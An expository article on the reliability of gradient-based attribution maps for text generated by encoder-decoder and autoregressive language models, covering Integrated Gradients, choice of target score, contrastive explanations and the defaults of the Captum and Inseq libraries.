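# Reliability of gradient attributions for generated text in encoder-decoder and autoregressive models

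## How models generate text and what a gradient attribution measures

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. A program can use those probabilities to generate text one small piece, or token, at a time, and most translation systems, summarisers and chatbots work this way. A gradient attribution is meant to show which parts of the input mattered for a given piece of output. It is computed by treating the model as a mathematical function and differentiating one of the numbers it returns, the target score, with respect to each piece of the input. The result is an attribution map, a list with one score per input token. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which return a single label per image. It fits generated text less well because the output is a sequence, and the model computes each token from the ones before it.

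### How a model produces a sentence

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the network receives it. Many tokens are whole words and some are fragments. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper on an attribution toolkit of the same name, gives the example of "Explanation", which a tokeniser might split into "Expl" and "anation". The model has an embedding matrix with one row of $d$ numbers for every item in its vocabulary, and it looks up each token's row, called the token's embedding.

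The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, a layer has two parts, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) sets out for a typical case. Self-attention mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward network transforms each position separately. The model adds the output of each part to what was already there. After the last layer it converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every vocabulary item. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

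$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

With a vocabulary of three items and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A decoding rule now picks one token. It may take the most probable one or draw at random according to the probabilities. The program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accordingly treats every step as an ordinary classification over the vocabulary, with an input that grows by one token each time. If $x$ is the source or prompt, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the generated prefix, the probability of the whole output is the product of the step probabilities:

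$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99, so the phrase has a probability of about 0.38. Most of the uncertainty is in the first word, and the rest of the idiom is much more predictable after "think".

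### Two architectures

An encoder-decoder model, the classic design for translation, consists of two networks. The encoder processes the whole source at once, with each position able to attend to every other, and returns one vector per source token. The decoder generates the output, using self-attention over the prefix generated so far and cross-attention over the encoder's vectors. A source word can therefore affect an output word only through the encoder and then cross-attention. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) tracks these effects explicitly, without gradients. It multiplies the cross-attention contributions in each decoder layer by the contributions of the entire encoder, then adds the contributions that come through the prefix positions. A gradient covers the same routes automatically, through the chain rule.

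A decoder-only model, the design behind most chatbots, uses a single network to process one sequence of tokens, made up of the prompt followed by the generated prefix. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Prompt tokens and generated tokens go through the same embedding matrix and layers, and nothing in the architecture separates them. Anyone who wants scores for the prompt alone therefore has to specify where the prompt ends.

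In both designs, the generated prefix is an input to the next prediction. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier generated tokens may rightly receive high scores when the goal is to explain why the model predicted a particular next token. Inseq lets users of encoder-decoder models include the prefix in the attribution map or leave it out. Leaving it out makes sense when matching translated words to source words, but it hides other influences, such as the effect of the last generated word on the prediction to stop.

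### Attribution after the fact

Two operations in this process, choosing a token and looking up its embedding, have no useful derivative. If the model always picks the most probable token, a tiny change in the logits either leaves the choice the same or switches it to another token. The lookup has no useful derivative because a token's index cannot increase by a small amount. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) handle the lookup in the standard way in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, a paper on a general attribution library for PyTorch. They differentiate with respect to the embeddings that the lookup returns.

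Gradient attribution does not need to differentiate through the choice of tokens, because it begins only after generation has ended. Inseq first lets the model write its output and then attributes that output step by step. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes the same order, in which the user supplies a target text or the model generates one, and the tool then computes attributions for that text. In this procedure, called forced decoding, the tool feeds in $x$ and the finished tokens $y_{<t}$ at step $t$, then differentiates the model's score for $y_t$.

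A gradient attribution for a generated word treats the words generated before it as fixed, so it can understate the prompt's influence. Suppose a word in the prompt led a model to write "Paris" at the third step, and "Paris" then led it to write "Seine" at the ninth. The gradient for "Seine" includes the prompt's effect on the internal vectors at the position of "Paris", because those vectors depend smoothly on the prompt, but it leaves out the possibility that a different prompt would have put "London" there. The prompt word may therefore get a low score for "Seine" even though the model would not have written "Seine" without it. The score correctly measures the prompt word's effect with "Paris" held fixed, but a reader of the map may take it for the word's whole effect.

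Forced decoding can also be used to attribute text that the model did not generate, such as a translation with "she" where the model produced "he". Sarti and colleagues caution that a forced text may differ greatly from anything the model would naturally produce.

Attribution gives one list of scores for a classifier's prediction, but generated text requires a table with a row for every input token and a column for every output token. In the "think outside the box" example, "innovate" receives 0.7 of the credit for "think", then 0.45, 0.2 and 0.15 for the next three words, as the earlier words of the idiom receive more of the credit. The table also takes a lot of computation because each column needs its own gradient. A method that averages 100 gradients per column needs 20,000 for a 200-token answer.

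### The three basic formulas

Let $f$ be the target score for one output token and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the embeddings of the input tokens. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ is a vector with one entry for each of the $d$ coordinates of $x_i$, and each entry is the rate at which $f$ changes with that coordinate.

The gradient norm takes the length of this vector:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

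Input × gradient takes its dot product with the embedding itself:

$$s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, needs a reference input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance covered:

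$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The averaging corrects for saturation, where the gradient at the real input is close to zero even though the input matters.

The first formula measures something different from the other two. Suppose a model takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and computes the linear function $f = 5a + 2b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 4$. The gradient is 5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so a small change in $a$ moves the output more than the same change in $b$. However, $a$ contributes 0.5 to the output of 8.5 and $b$ contributes 8, which are the values input × gradient returns. If $b$ were −4, its gradient would still be 2, but its contribution would be −8. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if the input moved, while input × gradient measures contribution, or how much the input's current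 value adds to the score.

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, draw the same distinction but call the second quantity "saliency". Inseq and Captum both use "saliency" for the plain gradient, so it helps to check a paper's formula to see which quantity the term refers to.

For a linear function with an all-zero reference input, Integrated Gradients agrees with input × gradient. The two separate as soon as inputs interact. Let $f = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so that the output is 6. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, and input × gradient gives each of them 6, a total of 12 for an output of 6. Along the line from zero the gradients grow steadily from nothing to their final values, so their averages are half as large, and Integrated Gradients gives each input 3. The total is now right. This property is completeness:

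$$\sum_i s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, and completeness provides a way to check the result. For the product above, the standard sum gives a total of 6.6 with ten points, 6.3 with twenty and 6.06 with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to bring the total within 5% of the true difference for most of their networks. They advise developers to compare the two and add points if the gap is large. A small gap shows that the sum approximates the integral well, but not that $x'$ was a sensible starting point.

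The choice of reference input matters even in the linear case. If $b = 4$ in both the reference and real inputs, $b$ gets a score of zero, however much it adds to the output. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings because training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, though they acknowledge that such an input corresponds to no valid text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that an autoregressive model never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The model in that work learned to fill in masked tokens, so its mask embedding does represent missing information, but an ordinary chatbot has no equivalent embedding.

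### From a vector to one number

Input × gradient and Integrated Gradients both compute $d$ products per token, one for each embedding coordinate. The dot product in their formulas adds these products up. Many implementations combine them differently, which can reverse token rankings.

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding at each coordinate gives +3 and −3 for one token and +1 and +1 for another. Adding the products gives 0 and 2, so the second token ranks higher. Taking the length of each product vector gives about 4.2 and 1.4, so the first token ranks higher. The sum lets opposing effects cancel, as a measure of contribution should, while the length measures their overall magnitude regardless of sign.

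Both conventions are in use. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) evaluates Integrated Gradients separately with the length and with the mean over coordinates. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a study of models that fill in masked text over several rounds, adds up the coordinates, so prompt tokens that drive the model toward its output score positive and those that suppress the output score negative. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, version 0.3.3 of Inseq replaced the sum with the length as the default and rescaled the scores at each step to add up to one. The developers cited good faithfulness results for this procedure on Transformer models from Bastings and colleagues (2022), and found all-positive scores easier to interpret.

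After this treatment, Integrated Gradients scores are never negative and no longer add up to the difference in target score. Rescaling also removes their overall size, so they no longer show whether the input mattered a little or a lot at a given step. Two papers that both report "Integrated Gradients" may therefore be reporting quite different quantities.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An attribution map's faithfulness is how closely it reflects what the model used, and its plausibility is how sensible it looks to a person. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer needs faithfulness, because the point of looking inside a model is to find where it departs from human intuition.

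Two examples from Sundararajan and colleagues show that a map's faithfulness and plausibility can differ. They trained a classifier to identify what kind of answer a question calls for. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish ?", the map assigned credit to the name "charles" for the prediction that the answer is yes or no, which no person would give as a reason. If the classifier did learn a spurious link with the name, as they concluded, the map is faithful but implausible, and more useful because of it. In a translation from English to German, the same method credited "und" mostly to "and", and they remarked that the results make intuitive sense. But a bilingual dictionary would have produced the same pairs without any access to the model. Word-alignment studies of translation models call for care for this reason, since they score maps against human judgements of which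 words correspond.

Formal properties cannot establish that an attribution is faithful, so the evidence has to come from experiments on the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a map has one unknown per input feature and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many maps satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which $f$ is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference input of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to the first input, while Shapley–Shubik, a method from cost-sharing theory, assigns half to each. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

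### Where the methods came from

In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman explained image classifiers by approximating the network as a linear function near one image. They reduced each pixel's gradient to one score by taking the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. Bastings and Filippova credit Denil and colleagues (2015) with gradient × input and Li and colleagues (2016) with bringing gradients into language processing as explanations. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues extended gradient attribution to generated text by applying Integrated Gradients to Google's translation system, a recurrent network that predated the Transformer. They attributed the probability of each output token in "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren" to the tokens of "good morning ladies and gentlemen". Their reference input set every embedding to zero except the start and end markers, and they needed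 100 to 1,000 points because the network was strongly non-linear. In 2023 Sarti and colleagues released Inseq, a general tool built on Captum, and Captum added functions for language models. Gitpedia's *Inseq* dates version 0.7.0 to February 2026, and Inseq's *Intepretability for Sequence Generation Models* lists version 0.7.1, which supports most encoder-decoder and decoder-only models in the Transformers software library. Captum has reached version 0.9.0 and retired its visual interface, Captum Insights, according to Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. Since 2023 Inseq's developers have warned against using its explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings and have asked users to validate results case by case.

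## Turning a generated sequence into one number to differentiate

Computing a gradient requires a single number to differentiate, but a generated answer has one for every token. To find which parts of a prompt influenced a 200-token answer, someone can compute 200 attribution maps, one per output token, or combine the tokens' scores into one target score and compute a single map. The separate maps form the table of input and output tokens from the previous section, which Sarti and colleagues write as a matrix $A_{ij}$. The matrix keeps more detail, but a grid of 300 rows and 200 columns is too large to read at a glance, so people often merge its columns into one list. Both the way they merge the columns and the score they differentiate can change which input token ranks highest.

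### Adding the scores and adding the maps

Let $f_t$ be the target score for output token $t$. Differentiation is linear, so the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{x_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_{x_i} f_t$$

Taking the dot product with $x_i$ preserves this equality, so for input × gradient, the columns of the matrix add up to exactly the map for the summed score. The same holds for Integrated Gradients if every column uses the same reference input and path. Computing the map for the summed score directly takes only 100 gradients for the 200-token answer, compared with 20,000 for the full matrix.

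The equality fails for the gradient norm, because the length of a sum of vectors is not the sum of their lengths. If an input token has the gradient (3, 0) for one output token and (−3, 0) for the next, its gradient for the summed score is zero, but the two lengths add up to 6. Taking absolute values of signed scores causes the same problem.

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, A and B, and the model generates two tokens in reply. The signed contributions are as follows.

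| Prompt token | First output token | Second output token | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
| B | −1 | +4 | 3 | 5 |

B ranks first by the signed sum, and A ranks first by the sum of absolute values. Both calculations are correct. The signed sum measures how much each prompt token raised or lowered the total score, and A had no net effect on it. The sum of absolute values measures how strongly each prompt token affected the output in any direction, and A's effect was larger than B's. Users need the signed sum if they want to make this exact answer less likely, and the absolute values if they want to find every prompt token that influenced some part of it, since a token that strongly raised one word's score and lowered another's can have a signed sum of zero.

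Cancellation of this kind turns up in real maps too. Miglani and colleagues gave a model a short description of David, a lawyer from "Palm Coast, FL", followed by the start of a sentence about "His" interests, and attributed the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". They used Shapley values, which come from repeatedly replacing parts of the prompt and not from gradients, but the arithmetic of adding them up is the same. "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. Merging the scores for the three activities gives these totals:

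| Part of the prompt | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | −0.25 | 1.18 | +0.47 |
| Palm Coast | −0.07 | 2.23 | +1.08 |
| FL | −0.11 | 1.32 | +0.61 |
| lawyer | +0.59 | 0.99 | +0.76 |
| His | −0.10 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

The city has the strongest influence by absolute value but almost none by signed sum, while "lawyer" ranks fourth by absolute value and first by signed sum. The last column uses the default rule for merging a span of tokens in Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023), which keeps the score with the largest absolute value. Under this rule, "lawyer" ranks second.

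### Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities

The choice of the per-token score $f_t$ matters as much as the method of adding the scores. $f_t$ is usually the output token's logit, probability or log probability.

The log-probability has the clearest meaning in a sum. Because the probability of a whole output is a product of step probabilities, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

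Summed log-probability is the log-likelihood of the sequence. For "think outside the box", with step probabilities of 0.5, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.99, the logarithms are −0.69, −0.20, −0.06 and −0.01. They add up to −0.96, the logarithm of 0.38, which is the phrase's probability.

The four probabilities add up to 3.25. This is the expected number of positions, out of four, at which a word sampled from the model would match the given word if the earlier words were kept fixed. A sum of logits has no such interpretation, because a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits at the same step.

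The gradients make the difference precise. The log-probability of token $y$ is its logit minus a normalising term:

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating the second term with the chain rule gives $\sum_v e^{z_v} \nabla z_v \,/ \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and each $e^{z_v}$ divided by the total is the probability $p_v$. So

$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v$$

The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. An input therefore gets credit for raising the chosen token's logit only to the extent that it raises that logit more than it raises the others. The probability gradient is the same vector multiplied by the token's probability, $\nabla p_y = p_y \nabla \log p_y$.

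In this example, the model outputs the most probable item from the previous section's three-item vocabulary, which has logits of 2, 1 and 0 and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One input raises all three logits at a rate of 1. Another raises the first logit at a rate of 0.5, lowers the second at the same rate and leaves the third unchanged. The raw logit gives the inputs gradients of 1 and 0.5, which ranks the first input higher even though it has no effect on the prediction. The log-probability gives them gradients of 0 and 0.29.

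### Adding the same amount to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, turned this observation into a general objection to logit gradients. Adding the same function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit of a classifier leaves the probabilities, the training loss and the loss gradient unchanged, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. But the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and since $g$ can be any function, the attribution map can be made to look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

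Summing over a generated sequence can make the problem worse. If the shared term at step $t$ is $g_t(x)$, a sum of raw logits includes $\sum_t g_t(x)$, which affects the input tokens' attributions but not the model's predictions. If the same $g$ appears at each of 200 steps, the sum includes it 200 times, while the contributions that do affect the choice of words may partly cancel.

Every ordinary language model has a shared term of this kind. The model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden vector $h$ by a matrix with one row $w_v$ per vocabulary item, so that $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. If $\bar w$ is the average of all the rows, then

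$$z_v = (w_v - \bar w) \cdot h + \bar w \cdot h$$

The last term is the same for every vocabulary item. Subtracting $\bar w$ from every row would change the logit maps but not the predictions.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies the argument to an image classifier, modified so that every logit depends strongly on one corner position of a late layer. After the modification, the Grad-CAM heatmap for a soccer ball changed radically when computed from logits but did not change when computed from probabilities.

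This proves that logit maps can be arbitrary, but not that they are arbitrary in models nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that logit gradients look orderly in standard classifiers because the logits implicitly model what typical images of each class look like, and the gradients reflect this implicit model. In experiments on a set of small images, training that brought the implicit model closer to the real data made the maps clearer, and training that pushed it away made them less clear. If the hypothesis is right, a logit map contains information about how typical the input is, not about how the model decides between outputs.

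Evidence from image classifiers is mixed on whether to explain logits or probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an example in which a logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlights a boxer dog in the picture. Using probabilities avoids this because it subtracts the heatmaps of the competing classes. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) also argues for probabilities, and reports preliminary tests in which log-probabilities gave much the same heatmaps. But in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests maps on models with planted triggers, explaining logits located the relevant region better than explaining probabilities did. All of these models return one label per image, so they have no sum over steps in which shared terms could accumulate. The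 mathematical case against summed logits for generated text is strong despite the mixed results on images.

### Which output tokens dominate the sum

A sum over output tokens looks as if it treats them equally. In fact each target score gives them different weights, which become visible when the chosen token's own term is taken out of the average in the log-probability gradient:

$$\nabla \log p_y = (1 - p_y)\left(\nabla z_y - \sum_{v \neq y} \frac{p_v}{1 - p_y} \nabla z_v\right)$$

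The bracket compares the chosen token's logit with a weighted average of the other tokens' logits. The factor in front, which is $p_y(1 - p_y)$ for probabilities, weights this comparison in the sum over output tokens.

| Probability of the output token | Factor in summed log-probability | Factor in summed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

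Summed log-probability gives the most weight to uncertain or improbable tokens. In "think outside the box", the weights are 0.5, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.01, so "think" accounts for two thirds of the total. Summed probability gives little weight to both confident and very improbable tokens, which matters for sampled text and for forced text that the model wouldn't have generated. Summed logits don't apply any such weighting, so an almost inevitable token counts in full.

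Function words such as "the" and "of", together with punctuation, make up a large share of ordinary text, so in a sum of logits they can outweigh the few words that carry an answer's content. Log-probability reduces the weight of those that are predictable from grammar, but its weights reflect the model's uncertainty rather than a word's importance. If a model splits its probability about evenly between "but" and "however", the chosen word has a factor near 0.5. A name copied from the source with a probability of 0.99 has a factor of only 0.01, because the gradient vanishes for confident predictions, even though the name may be the one word the user wants explained.

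Integrated Gradients weighs the tokens differently because it also evaluates the gradient at points where the model is less confident. By completeness, the scores for one output token add up to the change in its log-probability from the reference input, which is an artificial "empty" input, to the real input. Suppose "the" and a rare name both have a probability of 0.99 with the real input, but with the reference input "the" has a probability of 0.05 and the name has a probability of one in a million. The scores then total 3.0 for "the" and 13.8 for the name. Summed log-probability therefore tends to favour rare content words under Integrated Gradients, though how strongly depends on what the model predicts from the reference input.

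A longer output adds more terms to the sum, so the totals for a 20-token and a 200-token answer are not comparable. Dividing each total by the number of tokens in the answer puts them on a common scale without changing how the inputs rank within each answer. Even after this division, a single map combines attributions for the whole answer. A long answer may draw on one part of the prompt in its first sentence and another part in its last, which is one reason such maps can be flat.

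For a single gradient, differentiating the probability of the whole sequence (not a sum of step probabilities) gives the same ranking as differentiating the log-likelihood, because the first gradient is the second multiplied by the sequence probability. The values are inconveniently small, though. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 7 in 10 billion.

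### How far the maps differ in practice

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* measures how much the choice of target score changes attributions in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered the first 120 validation questions in Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, always choosing the most probable token and generating at most 16 tokens per answer. The experiment computed Integrated Gradients from all-zero embeddings for the logit, log-probability and probability of the generated tokens, keeping everything else the same, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

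| Target scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones. Changing only the target score typically replaced two or three of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

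The lowest figure is the most surprising, because the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ only by the factor $p_y$, which is the same for every input token. A single gradient for one output token would therefore rank the input tokens identically in both cases. Integrated Gradients, however, averages gradients along a path on which $p_y$ changes. Where the input is still nearly empty and the answer improbable, the probability gradient is close to zero, while the log-probability gradient may be large, so the two averages weight parts of the path differently.

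The result covers one attribution method, one autoregressive model and short factual answers. Integrated Gradients also had large numerical errors on this model, because the choice of sub-networks changes abruptly along the integration path. Some of the disagreement may come from those errors rather than from the target scores. Comparing two maps for the same score, computed with different numbers of points along the path, would help separate the two causes.

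### Why this token and not that one

Even when the score for a single token is well chosen, attributions for it combine several reasons for the prediction. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Input × gradient usually gives the most credit to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it does not explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking".

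Their remedy is to name an alternative token, called the foil, and differentiate the difference between the two outputs. With target $y$ and foil $f$, the contrastive gradient is

$$g^*_i = \nabla_{x_i}(z_y - z_f)$$

The contrastive gradient norm is the length of this vector, which Yin and Neubig compute by adding up the absolute values of its coordinates. Contrastive input × gradient is the vector's dot product with $x_i$. Support that an input word gives equally to both tokens cancels out. In their example, "from" supports "barking" and "crying" alike, so it loses most of its credit. "Dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", because people less often want to stop walking.

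The subtraction also removes any amount added to every logit, so the contrastive score is immune to the objection of Srinivas and Fleuret. The difference between two logits even equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because the normalising term is the same for both. The log-probability gradient can itself be rewritten as a blend of contrasts:

$$\nabla \log p_y = \sum_v p_v \nabla (z_y - z_v)$$

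The gradient of the chosen token's log-probability compares that token with every token in the vocabulary, weighting each comparison by the probability the model assigned to the other token. A contrastive map uses only one of these comparisons.

Yin and Neubig tested contrastive maps on GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, the word "teenagers" determines that "themselves" is correct and the foil "herself" is not. Across 12 types of sentence, contrastive maps generally ranked such deciding words higher than ordinary maps did, and the advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. Ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. In a separate study, people who saw contrastive maps became significantly better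 at predicting which of two words GPT-2 would choose.

The grammar test measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness, because it compares maps with the words that should matter grammatically. It also compares maps for a difference between outputs with maps for a single output. If the single output was a logit, some of the improvement may come from removing the part shared by all logits, and a log-probability map might have achieved some of the same improvement without a foil.

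Implementations differ in what they subtract. Inseq offers a difference of logits, which its source code identifies as Yin and Neubig's original target, and a difference of probabilities, which Sarti and colleagues use to explain the method. The two can give different results. Suppose an input raises the probability of "barking" from 0.4 to 0.6 and that of "crying" from 0.2 to 0.3. The difference in probability grows from 0.2 to 0.3, so the input gets credit. But the difference in logits stays the same, because "barking" is still twice as probable as "crying".

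With longer outputs, it is less clear which tokens to compare. Inseq gives the example of "helpless" and "helpful", which a tokeniser may split into two and three pieces, so the pieces do not match one to one. According to Ecosyste.ms, since version 0.5.0 Inseq has aligned texts of different lengths from the right by default, and it can also match tokens by meaning with a separate multilingual model. Subtracting the log-likelihood of one complete output from that of the other avoids the matching, because each log-likelihood is a sum over that output's own tokens. Someone still has to write the alternative output, and a different alternative gives a different attribution map.

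### Scoring the whole distribution

When a sentence has many acceptable translations, the word the model produced is partly an accident, so there may be no single token worth explaining. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) proposes three target scores, two of which do not depend on the chosen token. All three have the form $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final hidden vector and $v$ is a fixed direction. An input token's attribution score is the norm of the gradient of $v \cdot h$ with respect to that token's embedding. One backward pass per target gives the scores for all input tokens.

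*Semantic Scope* sets $v$ to the chosen token's row in the output matrix. The target score is then that token's raw logit, so the method is the usual gradient norm and the logit-shift objection fully applies.

*Fisher Scope* asks which input tokens most change the predicted distribution as a whole. A natural measure of such change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after a small change to the input. Its gradient is useless here, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, and a function is flat at its minimum. Liu and colleagues therefore use its curvature, which the Fisher information matrix describes:

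$$F = W^\top \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) W$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The vector $v$ is the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small step of $h$ changes the distribution most. Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ leaves $F$ unchanged, so this score, unlike the raw logit, does not change either.

*Temperature Scope* uses the length of $h$ as its target score. For a fixed direction of $h$, a longer vector spreads the logits further apart and makes the prediction more confident. The score is therefore meant to explain the model's certainty, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for numerical forecasts. A real change to an input word also alters the direction of $h$, which the score does not measure.

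In a case study on Dante's *Inferno*, Fisher Scope linked "world" to its literal translation, "mondo". Where the Italian allowed many English phrasings, it spread the attribution across the relevant source phrase. Liu and colleagues also ran a deletion test with six models and two datasets, one of passages whose last word depends on distant context and one of German–English translations. They replaced the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the correct token's log-probability. The better of Fisher and Temperature Scope significantly beat the better of Integrated Gradients and input × gradient in 10 of the 12 model–dataset combinations, although neither of the new scores uses the correct token.

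The margins were often small. On the long-context passages with the smallest Llama model, both scores reached 1.32, compared with 1.28 for input × gradient and 0.26 for random deletion. Choosing the best new score separately for each combination also favours the new methods. The test did not include a contrastive target. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that shift the whole distribution are usually the same ones its likely predictions depend on.

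Fisher and Temperature Scope give the same map for "Paris" as for "London" at the same position after the same words, so they cannot explain why the model chose one over the other. All three scores are lengths, which are never negative, so adding them over the output tokens measures total influence. A word that supported one part of an answer and opposed another will therefore rank high.

### What Captum and Inseq compute by default

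The two main software libraries differ at almost every step. In Captum, the gradient class for language models always differentiates the log-probability of each output token. It sums the scores across embedding coordinates with their signs, discards the scores of earlier output tokens, and returns a matrix with a row for each output token, along with the signed sum of those rows. This sum is an attribution map for the sequence's log-likelihood, in which positive and negative scores can cancel. A separate class for methods that alter the prompt also uses log-probability by default, and probability is the only alternative.

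Inseq's default target is the probability of the next token, but users can select the logit, the log-probability, the entropy of the distribution or a contrastive score. For gradient methods, Inseq then takes the length and applies the rescaling described in the previous section. It displays the full matrix, and the user decides whether and how to merge its columns.

Inseq's *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* justifies the default by saying that going from logits to probabilities "doesn't affect the attribution scores". This is incorrect, because the probability gradient subtracts the average logit gradient over the vocabulary and the logit gradient does not. Going from log-probability to probability, however, doesn't affect the rescaled scores for the gradient norm or input × gradient, because the two versions differ only by a constant factor within each column, which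 Inseq's rescaling removes. With Integrated Gradients the factor varies along the path, so rescaling cannot remove it.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* describes Captum and Inseq as typically scoring the next token's log-probability, which is accurate for Captum but not for Inseq's default. The difference matters most for a map of a whole answer. Captum's signed sum keeps the weight each output token gets from its log-probability, and lets positive and negative attributions cancel. Summing Inseq's rescaled columns gives every output token a total weight of one, so a comma with a probability of 0.99 counts as much as the most uncertain word in the answer.

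## Credit given to the model's own earlier words

A translation model that has just written "Le chien est" takes those three words as input when it predicts "noir". A gradient attribution for "noir" can score them in the same way as the words of the English source sentence. Whoever computes the attribution map has to decide whether to include them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Giang Nguyen) calls tokens that may receive a score "eligible". A map can treat both the source or prompt and the generated prefix as eligible, or only the source or prompt.

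### Holding the prefix fixed

When the prefix is left out of the map, only the prompt tokens receive scores, but the prefix stays in the forward pass, the computation from input to output, with its real embeddings. Without "Le chien est", the model would be choosing the first word of the translation, and "noir" would be a poor candidate.

The gradient norm and input × gradient need no extra step to hold the generated prefix constant. Both use a single gradient at the real input, and the derivative with respect to one prompt token's embedding treats every other embedding as constant. Removing the prefix from the attribution map therefore does not change the prompt tokens' scores or their order.

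Integrated Gradients is different because it moves the input along a path. If the prefix is eligible, the path starts from an empty prompt and an empty prefix, and both fade in together. If the prefix is fixed, only the prompt fades in. Nguyen implements this with a reference input that is zero at the prompt positions and equal to the real embeddings at the generated positions. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the formula is then zero for every prefix token, so the prefix gets exactly no credit, and completeness takes a new form:

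$$\sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} s_i = f(x, y_{<t}) - f(x', y_{<t})$$

The scores now divide up what the prompt adds once the prefix is in place, which may be much less than the whole prediction.

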